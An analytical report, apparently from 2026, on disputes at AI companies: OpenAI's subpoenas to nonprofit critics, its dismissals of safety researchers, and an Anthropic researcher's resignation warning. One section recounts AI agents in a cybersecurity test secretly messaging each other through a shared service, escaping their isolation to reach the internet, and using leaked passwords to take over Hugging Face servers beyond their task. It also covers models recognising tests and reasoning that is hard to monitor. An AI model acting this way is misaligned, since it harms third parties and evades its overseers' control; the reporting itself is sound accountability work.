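Kwon wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only offered comments to harmonise it with other standards. OpenAI had written to the governor's office asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports Calvin's view that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. Kwon's post supports that view, since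 Kwon wrote that OpenAI had signed the EU code and was testing models with the federal government. OpenAI may never have formally opposed the bill, but it asked for a change that would probably have excused it from much of the law.

### Was Musk behind the groups?

OpenAI's suspicion was stronger for some groups than for others.

| Group | Reasons for suspicion | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
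| Encode | It filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments | Calvin says Musk has never funded it and that it has never spoken to him |
| The Midas Project | It campaigned against the restructuring, and Kwon called it "suddenly newly formed" | Johnston says Musk doesn't fund it, and that its tax filing showed income below $75,000 in the previous year |
| San Francisco Foundation | It questioned the restructuring | Bell says it told OpenAI months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk |
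| Future of Life Institute | Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for AI safety research | No public evidence shows that he directed its criticism of OpenAI |
| LASST and Ekō | They campaigned against the restructuring | Page says both have publicly criticised Musk |
| CANI | Its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC | The owners say they named the company after the street, once called Tesla Street |

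The institute is the only one of the seven with a well-known donation from Musk, which he made in the year he helped found OpenAI. That donation is little evidence of who was funding the institute a decade later. It may explain why OpenAI named FLI in its requests to Encode, since Musk's money could have reached other groups through the institute, although there is no public evidence that it did.

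OpenAI went furthest with CANI. It described the group's chair, Jeffrey Gardner, as a "prop" used to "hide the true identity" of an opponent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. Gardner taught students preparing for the law school entrance exam. His landlords, an elderly couple, said that Musk knew nothing about their company. That rules out the house as a clue to Musk's involvement, but it doesn't show who paid for CANI, so a narrow question about its donors was more reasonable than OpenAI's evidence made it seem.

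Gizmodo also reports that, on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested they were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to "reveal themselves". These replies were about the organisations rather than their argument. Even if Musk had funded every group on the call, that would not have changed the strength of their argument that the restructuring would take control and assets away from a charity. His funding would have been relevant to the harassment claim and to how far readers should trust facts that only the groups could vouch for.

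OpenAI had better grounds for asking about Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that court filings from August 2025 showed Musk had approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance the takeover, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent or made a bid. The filings show that Musk was looking for rich partners to buy OpenAI, but they are not evidence that either man was paying nonprofits to criticise it.

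The groups' denials are self-interested, and outsiders can't inspect all of their accounts. But no payment from Musk for any group's campaign against the restructuring appears to have become public before or during the 2026 trial. OpenAI's suggestion that he was behind its critics is unsupported for Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, and untested for CANI.

### What the magistrate judge decided

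The magistrate judge who handled evidence disputes in Musk's case at first let OpenAI investigate the $97.4 billion bid. In his order of 9 July 2025, he wrote that the bid might be inconsistent with the arguments Musk planned to make at trial. It was awkward for Musk to accuse OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission for profit if he had tried to buy it himself.

By late August, Musk's lawyers were complaining of "expansive discovery" unrelated to the first phase of the trial. According to Malay Mail (2025), OpenAI answered that its requests about the bid were targeted and would "span weeks, not years". Musk's side had said that few documents existed because most of the discussions were oral. OpenAI argued that this made questioning the people involved under oath more important.

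The magistrate judge sided with Musk. Field quotes the judge as saying he was reconsidering his earlier decision after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that the judge had blocked further discovery on the offer and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, and that these subjects would have to wait.

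The judge's reported order was about the bid and Meta. It undercut request 9 and the parts of requests 2 and 3 that dealt with Meta, and it supports the general complaint that OpenAI asked for too much. But the judge does not appear to have ruled on whether OpenAI could obtain Encode's messages about SB 53 or Johnston's conversations with former employees. Critics have sometimes read more into the order than he decided. Thezvi, for example, wrote in a passage about Encode that the judge had admonished OpenAI for how far its inquiries went.

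### Would a court have enforced them?

A party to a lawsuit can ask for a great deal of information, and the recipient can refuse, so Calvin overstated his case when he wrote that OpenAI "had no legal right to ask for this information". It is less clear whether a judge would have ordered him to hand anything over.

OpenAI would have had to show more than ordinary relevance to get some of the material. The US Constitution protects people's freedom to organise politically, and forcing a group to reveal its donors or private strategy can discourage them from joining it. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a party seeking a political campaign's internal messages must show that they are highly relevant, that the request is carefully tailored, and that the information isn't available elsewhere.

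Some of OpenAI's requests would probably have been much easier to justify under that test than others. A question about Musk's donations was narrow and directly relevant to the harassment claim, though Musk himself could have answered it. Most documents about OpenAI's own governance were available from OpenAI. It is hard to see how all of Encode's work on SB 53 could have helped prove that Musk was harassing the company. Page accepted that OpenAI was entitled to information from outsiders about the alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well founded, but said that these requests were neither.

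Former employees' communications with the groups might have had less protection than those among the groups' own staff. The 2010 ruling dealt with a campaign's internal communications, and an email between Encode and a former OpenAI employee is not clearly internal. A judge could still have refused to order its release if it was irrelevant or the search was too burdensome.

OpenAI does not appear to have filed a motion to compel against any of the nonprofits, so no judge had to decide whether to enforce the subpoenas. It had filed one against Meta, so it was willing to go to court for documents it wanted badly enough. Its lawyers may have concluded that the groups had little useful information, or that a motion would fail after the August order. On 10 October Kwon wrote that discovery was closed and that most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered". The subpoena to FLI had arrived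 only eight days earlier, which left almost no time to obtain anything from the group.

The bid did come up at the trial in 2026. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the way to wide-ranging evidence about his offer. OpenAI had therefore been right that the bid could matter, but the opportunity to introduce this evidence came from questioning Musk, not from the nonprofits. Musk lost because he had sued too late, and nothing reported from the trial showed that he had funded the groups' campaigns.

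### The effect on critics

A subpoena can discourage people from speaking even if it is lawful and partly relevant. Grimmelmann said the groups would face high legal bills whether they searched their records or fought the demand, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

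Johnston told Field that he later tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. This is his own account, and small advocacy groups that criticise large companies may struggle to get such insurance anyway. But if he is right, the subpoena did lasting harm even though he never had to hand over everything OpenAI wanted.

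Criticism also came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, replied to Calvin's thread that "this doesn't seem great". He said he was speaking for himself and might be risking his career by commenting. He accepted that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but argued that OpenAI could fight him using public information.

Achiam compared the subpoenas to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which he called the company's most significant crisis so far. He praised Daniel Kokotajlo as "genuinely heroic" for his part in that dispute, and said the lesson was that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". His comments show that a senior employee who shared the company's view of Musk thought the subpoenas were a mistake, but they aren't evidence of intimidation, because he gave no inside information about why the lawyers had chosen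 these groups.

In 2024 OpenAI apologised for its exit agreements within days and released most former employees from the promises in them, but in 2025 Kwon conceded nothing about the subpoenas and wrote a second post defending them. Steven Adler, OpenAI's former head of product safety, said that its staff ought to know what its lawyers were doing and that he suspected almost none of them did.

The groups that received subpoenas continued to speak publicly. Calvin spoke to the San Francisco Standard about his subpoena in September, while SB 53 awaited the governor's signature. He withheld the details until the bill became law because, he told Goldman, he had not wanted a fight with OpenAI to distract from it. Johnston has continued to give interviews. Bell complained that reporters covered the subpoenas instead of OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed in October 2025 while the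 dispute was still in the news.

Any wider effect is harder to measure, because nobody can count the groups that decided not to criticise OpenAI or the former employees who decided not to talk to advocacy groups. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2026 that the subpoenas were one of several concerns nonprofit leaders had about OpenAI and its foundation. The subpoenas also made promises of confidentiality less reliable for former employees, because even a small nonprofit that sincerely wants to protect a source may not be able to pay for the lawyers it would need.

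## OpenAI's dismissals for mishandling information

OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits could have revealed which former employees had talked to outsiders, but the company has more direct power over current staff, whom it can dismiss for breaking its rules on confidential information. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned the board about weak security. Around 1 October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the same week that David Robinson published his criticism of the company's culture. All four dismissed researchers said they had followed normal practice and that OpenAI had other reasons for dismissing them.

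Google had given a similar reason for dismissing Margaret Mitchell in 2021. As in her case, even a proven breach wouldn't show that the critic's warnings were wrong. But the accusation may be true, and an AI company has good reason to control who shares its research outside the company, because the research can be very valuable to competitors and can help attackers.

### Aschenbrenner's two documents

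Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments, above all China's, from stealing its models and research secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he first shared the memo with colleagues and a few leaders, and sent it to some board members only after a serious security incident. He said human resources then gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

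OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner months later over a different document. He described it as rough ideas about the safety and security measures the company would need on the way to AGI. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and that staff often shared safety ideas this way. By his account, when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this secret, because OpenAI had publicly given itself four years from July 2023 to solve superintelligence alignment. The company also accused him of not being open with its investigators about who had received the document, and he said he had not remembered at first.

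Nearly all of this account comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, presented the details of the firing as true "at least according to Leopold". OpenAI has not published the document, so outsiders can't judge whether the line about AGI was its most sensitive passage or just the one Aschenbrenner chose to repeat.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. He did not say that OpenAI had invented the leak. On his account, the company had two reasons, and his complaint to the board made the punishment for the leak harsher. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. This denial contradicts his account and is untested without notes from the dismissal meeting, which could show who is right.

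The same *Times* article revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. In April 2023, executives told staff and the board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

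The breach supports Aschenbrenner's general concern, because a lone hacker did part of what he feared a government would attempt. It gives less support to his warning about the theft of models, because the hacker never reached them. It may not be the incident he described to Patel, since OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and told its board before he joined, whereas he said his incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo.

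The breach has no bearing on why OpenAI dismissed him, because a company with poor security can still dismiss someone for a genuine leak.

### The Hugging Face breach

The 2026 dismissals came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how the break-in happened.

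The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran each agent on an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but let the agents download software through a shared internal service. During training runs in May, agents had used this service to secretly exchange messages and reach the internet. They did so again in July, after their heavy use crashed the service and OpenAI rebuilt it.

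Agents that were stuck on hard tasks then looked for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July, one found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next few days, the group used these passwords and previously unknown software flaws to take control of dozens of the platform's servers. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task. They carried on because they had read about a version of the test that also checked how an agent found its answer, though OpenAI's version did not check this.

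OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. It also admitted that one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI let two safety organisations, the nonprofit evaluator METR and Redwood Research, investigate why the agents had behaved as they did. The investigators' initial access was insufficient, and OpenAI twice let them come back for more information. They published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Someone at OpenAI had to decide what to tell the investigators about a security failure that embarrassed the company and might still help attackers.

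### The three researchers

That job fell largely to Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He had also studied why OpenAI's new Astra models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If this text reflects what the model is doing, people and software can read it to catch a model planning to cheat. Researchers call this property monitorability and worry about losing it.

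Balesni also took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and he was trying to get several AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could read. He had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Wang, who did not investigate the breach, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees, made the term popular.

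*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and mission advisers. They answered several accusations, said that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, and asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. Each also posted a separate account on X.

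### OpenAI's statements and the researchers' answers

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first told the press the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 7 October an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, later shared with reporters, that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (AFP, 2026) reports that a spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" after the letter appeared, and that on 9 October OpenAI said on X that it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed.

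OpenAI's accusation became more serious over nine days but no more specific. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three dismissed employees had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

| Subject | OpenAI's statements | The researchers' accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | Korbak: the way he communicated with METR. Balesni: "speaking too much" to outside safety groups. Wang: opening an executive's email |
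| Contact with outside evaluators | The misconduct went beyond sharing information with an evaluation group | Korbak was METR's official contact. Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| The executive's email | No details | Wang had access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and opened one sensitive email by accident |
| The leak to a news site about Astra | No specific accusation | None of them was the source |
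| Safety concerns | The decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni: OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext |
| Procedure | A "thorough investigation" | Korbak: no details and nothing in writing |

OpenAI's statements give some support to Korbak's version. According to Forlini, the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. But a spokesperson said the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of it. The spokesperson may not have meant METR, although that was the group Korbak dealt with.

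### What Korbak and Balesni denied

Some denials in the researchers' letter are firmer than others, so it needs to be read as closely as a company's statement. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, published an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the concerns it raised. In their firmest denial, the three researchers say that they were not the source and do not know who was.

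Korbak was an obvious suspect because he worked on the problem that the article described. The letter argues that he and his colleagues had no motive, since the article undermined their attempt to agree limits with other companies. That is plausible but proves little, because people often leak things that end up hurting their own cause. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that, in the wider debate about the model, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly warned against a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. The three therefore agreed with Pachocki about the danger. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this leak, so they were denying rumours, and their denial doesn't settle whether they mishandled information in some other way.

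The letter is more cautious about METR. It says that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies, that he "did his best", and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". The first two phrases describe his intentions and don't rule out that he told METR something a manager had wanted to withhold, or missed a rule change during the investigation. An employer might reasonably correct such a mistake, but dismissing someone for it would be harsh if the rules were that unsettled.

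Balesni acknowledged sharing materials with people outside OpenAI, but said that he removed the sensitive details first, that he checked with his managers throughout, and that board members and top executives knew about the project and supported it. He wrote on X that he "never shared company IP". Much of this should be easy to check from his emails to managers and the documents he sent. It is harder to settle who decides what counts as sensitive. Aschenbrenner had also edited his document before he sent it, and OpenAI still objected to a line in it.

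Both disputes depend on what was customary at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that staff normally showed safety ideas to outside researchers, and the 2026 letter says that close contact with outside experts had been the norm since the company's early days. If they were right, OpenAI punished people for doing what their colleagues did freely. But Aschenbrenner's widely reported case showed staff that OpenAI might treat this kind of sharing as a leak. A careful researcher could then have gotten written permission. OpenAI could equally have published a clear rule, and the letter's request for one suggests that staff still found the limits unclear more than two years later.

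### The executive's inbox

Wang acknowledges opening one sensitive email meant for an executive, and she says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing the executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. She could not remove it herself, and her email program mixed the two inboxes together, so she couldn't tell whose message she was opening. She says she told the executive within minutes.

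If this is accurate, that one email doesn't easily explain her dismissal. Several records could confirm it: when she was first given access, her requests to IT, when the message was opened, and her report to the executive. They would also show whether she had opened other emails of the executive's. OpenAI says the three broke its policies more than once, which would be consistent with her having read the executive's mail for longer, but it hasn't said how many of the violations were hers or what they were.

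The letter also mentions rumours inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". It says that the assumption behind them is mistaken and that nobody at the company ever raised the subject with the three, but it doesn't explain who supposedly shared the memo or with whom. Either the company relied on this allegation without putting it to them, which would make its investigation less thorough than it claimed, or it didn't rely on it and the rumours damaged their reputations needlessly.

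### What METR and OpenAI's staff have said

METR has its own copies of Korbak's messages and could say whether he sent anything surprising. It declined to comment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Its silence isn't evidence for either side. METR depends on AI companies for access, may have promised to keep OpenAI's information confidential, and at the time had an obvious interest in OpenAI's plans for outside evaluators. An evaluator in that position can't be relied on to speak publicly for an employee who helped it, even if the employee did nothing wrong.

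It is also hard to hear from current employees. The main statement from someone still at the company is the research leader's memo, which gives management's view. In it, the research leader praised the researchers' work and "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. The researchers said that colleagues were now afraid to speak and that people inside OpenAI were spreading vague rumours to discredit them. They had been gone for a week when they wrote this, so they were relying on what friends had told them.

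Staff could plausibly still be afraid, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Korbak said that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Colleagues who heard about this without learning what he had done wrong would struggle to tell which of their own habits could get them dismissed. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing anything about the three by telling staff exactly what they may share with evaluators and who has to approve it.

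The three posted their accounts on X, but none responded to NPR's interview requests. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had tested either side's account.

### Did OpenAI cut back outside evaluation?

In their letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, or to give outside evaluators "much more limited access and scope". On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI replied to the letter on 9 October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks.

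That reply proved accurate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Under one of the agreements, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine the methods people use to control them, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another agreement, under which Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

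OpenAI therefore did not end its work with METR. Six weeks after dismissing Balesni, it also hired the organisation he had helped to found, to work on a question close to the one he and Korbak had worked on. A company trying to shut out safety organisations would hardly have done that. Redwood Research, METR's partner in the August investigation, was not among the four.

The agreements give outsiders more access than they had in August, when METR and Redwood called their own investigation "brief", but less than Altman promised. Safety researchers said the programme fell far short of his pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but argued that four-month and six-week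 pilots with restricted access do not amount to ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling commitments it had made under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

The letter was wrong about METR and partly right about scope. The agreements don't show that the dismissals caused the narrower terms. OpenAI may have found that employee-level access raised security problems it hadn't considered when Altman made his promise, or it may have meant to start small and expand later. The pilots' limits would be more worrying if OpenAI let the pilots lapse in the spring without replacing them.

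Apollo did win one useful right, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something important, readers may at least learn that Apollo couldn't see it. OpenAI's published rules also cover assessors' discussions with employees. This partly provides the clear procedures the letter asked for, though only for these four organisations.

### How to tell retaliation from discipline

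OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 raised the same question without involving confidential information. Beiermeister, a senior executive who led product policy, had opposed the plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI dismissed her for alleged sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", the radio station KFGO reported. In June 2026, an engineer alleged that Elon Musk's company xAI had fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. In both disputes, the concern the employee raised was separate from any misconduct, so investigators can ask whether the misconduct happened at all.

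Korbak's case is harder to judge because his job involved talking to METR, and he says OpenAI dismissed him for it. Nobody disputes that he talked to METR, so the case depends on whether he went beyond what OpenAI had allowed, and whether the company would have dismissed someone less outspoken for doing the same.

The timing of the dismissals is consistent with either retaliation or a real breach of the rules. All three researchers had posted on X in September calling for slower AI development or pointing out safety problems, according to a CNBC report that Bot Mutiny summarised, and OpenAI dismissed them within weeks. The posts gave OpenAI a possible motive for retaliation. But Korbak and Balesni had also just spent the summer handling some of the company's most sensitive information, which gave them many chances to break a rule.

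The order of events could be more revealing in Beiermeister's case. If her colleague complained before she objected to the erotica plan, OpenAI could hardly have invented the complaint to punish her for objecting. If he complained afterwards, investigators would want to know what prompted him. In Aschenbrenner's case, the important period is between the warning he says he received for contacting the board and the start of the leak investigation. The investigation would look more like retaliation if it began as a search for something he had done wrong than if it began because someone reported a leak.

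Written reasons for a dismissal are better evidence, especially if a manager wrote them before the dispute became public. Korbak says he received none. Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, and lawyers often advise them to say little, so a silent employer isn't necessarily hiding something. Privacy and the risk of a defamation suit give OpenAI good reason not to publish its findings, but they don't explain why it would refuse to give the details to the people it dismissed. Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly and predicted that it would not.

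OpenAI says the violations were repeated, so another document to look for is a warning, which employers often send when they discover a first violation. If OpenAI warned the three in August and they continued, its case is strong. If it found all the violations at once in late September and never gave anyone a chance to stop, "pattern of misconduct" may describe many similar messages sent during one project.

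**How a company treated similar cases** is often the most informative evidence, and the hardest for outsiders to obtain. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July petition, so signing it can't explain why the company singled out three people. Joshua Achiam publicly criticised the subpoenas in October 2025, thinking he might be risking his career, and was still at OpenAI the following February. These examples support the memo's claim that OpenAI tolerates open disagreement. They are less relevant to contact with evaluators, which may worry a company more than a critical post because evaluators can use what they learn in a published report.

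A closer comparison would be with other employees who dealt with METR, Apollo or similar groups. OpenAI's files should show whether it checked their messages too, and what it did when it found something similar. If Balesni's managers approved what he sent and kept their jobs, the company would need to explain why it blamed only him. If they had told him to stop, his account would be misleading on an important point. Wang's dismissal could likewise be compared with how OpenAI treated anyone else who kept access to an inbox for too long, as someone there probably has.

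A retaliation lawsuit could bring these records to light, though California's SB 53 gives Korbak, Balesni and Wang only partial protection. They may well count as covered employees because they worked on serious risks, but the law does not protect warnings to an outside evaluator such as METR. It might therefore protect a conversation with a board member, but not one with METR, about a model that had broken into another company's servers.

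SB 53 allows for mixed motives, which Aschenbrenner alleged in 2024, before the law existed. If a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for mishandling information. It would probably have to produce its policy, the messages that violated it, and the names of other people it had dismissed for the same violation.

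## Anthropic and Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said publicly that he was largely right about the danger. Most of the attacks on his motives came from outside the company. OpenAI, by contrast, dismissed three safety researchers in October and accused them of misconduct.

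Coxon, then 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post by 13 September.

### What Coxon claimed

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of the seven-post thread. The thread contains several kinds of claim, and only some can be checked.

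| What Coxon wrote | Kind of claim | What could test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" | Forecast | Later events |
| AI developers "earnestly believe" that their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over, and executives express more fear in private than in public | Fact about what other people think | Statements by those people |
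| At OpenAI, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" | Impression of former colleagues | A staff survey, or other employees' accounts |
| Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think nobody else will act responsibly | Explanation of the company's motives | Its leaders' own reasoning |
| A private company should not start the "endgame" on its own authority | Moral judgement | Argument, not evidence |
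| Preventing a global race may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" | Policy proposal | Argument about costs and feasibility |
| "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Overall verdict | Depends on what a responsible company would do |

Coxon didn't name any test that either company had skipped or any warning that a manager had overruled. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but didn't call it fake.

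Coxon narrowed the charge further the next day. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said.

Coxon was therefore accusing Anthropic of taking part in a race that he thought would lead to bad decisions, not of having already made them. Anyone who cites him as a witness to skipped safety tests at Anthropic is misusing his words. The admission leaves Anthropic with very little to deny, but it also counts in favour of his honesty, since someone trying to do as much damage as possible would have left it out.

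Coxon described some things he had seen himself. He told Mills that AI models often recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this helped people justify pushing ahead.

### Anthropic's official statement

An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had "always been transparent" about AI's risks and benefits. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards.

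The statement was mostly reassurance. A company's safeguards can be better than its competitors' and still not be good enough, and Coxon had said that two leading companies were falling short.

The scaling policy was a more specific answer, but Anthropic had weakened it seven months earlier, in February 2026, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The policy had originally committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up, whatever its competitors were doing. There is a serious argument for the change, because a pause by one company may achieve little if others carry on, and the company that pauses loses influence over them. But Coxon was objecting to this reasoning, and the policy Anthropic cited against him now gave him less of what he wanted than it had a year before.

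The spokesperson also said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable" way for AI companies to pace the release of powerful models together. Lawfulness is an issue because competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law. This was common ground with Coxon, who had written that recent accidents made such agreements between American companies more likely.

The spokesperson spoke of releasing models, but Coxon was mainly worried about companies building them. A system that helps design its own successor could become dangerous before any customer uses it. The break-ins at outside companies that summer all happened during internal testing, so a slower release schedule would not have prevented them.

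City AM also mentioned a *Financial Times* report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Outside testing before release is one of the few ways to check claims that Anthropic's safeguards are strong, though the institute missing one model doesn't show that they are weak.

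Anthropic did not question Coxon's competence or motives in the statement. There are no reports that it took legal action against him. The company had removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements in 2024.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the most quoted reply. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

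Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a longer account in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible competitors would otherwise win. He also said that researchers can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them, and that the nearest thing to a plan is to make AI good enough at alignment to align its successors. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

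These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe, because Hubinger and Marks were describing themselves and their colleagues. Marks's remark about seniority also fits Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened than they sound, but doesn't prove it. Marks's explanation of why Anthropic carries on was almost the same as Coxon's.

Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. Marks's "next few years" is closer to Coxon's timescale, but Marks gave no probability.

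Hubinger also didn't endorse Coxon's overall verdict that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. He agreed about the danger and the missing plan, but thought the company was "trying its best". City AM reports that he considered the risk from current models low. His concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build increasingly capable successors.

The replies are much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and nobody knows how to measure such a probability. The belief is also common outside Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The survey question, unlike Hubinger's estimate, had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger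 is considerably more worried than the typical respondent was.

In a report carried in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the Associated Press noted that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Hubinger's reply fits that suspicion poorly, because telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product is unlikely to help it sell shares. The suspicion was still reasonable, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Some readers were appalled. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the staff's agreement more shocking than the resignation.

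### Where Amodei agreed and where he didn't

Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as paddo quotes him.

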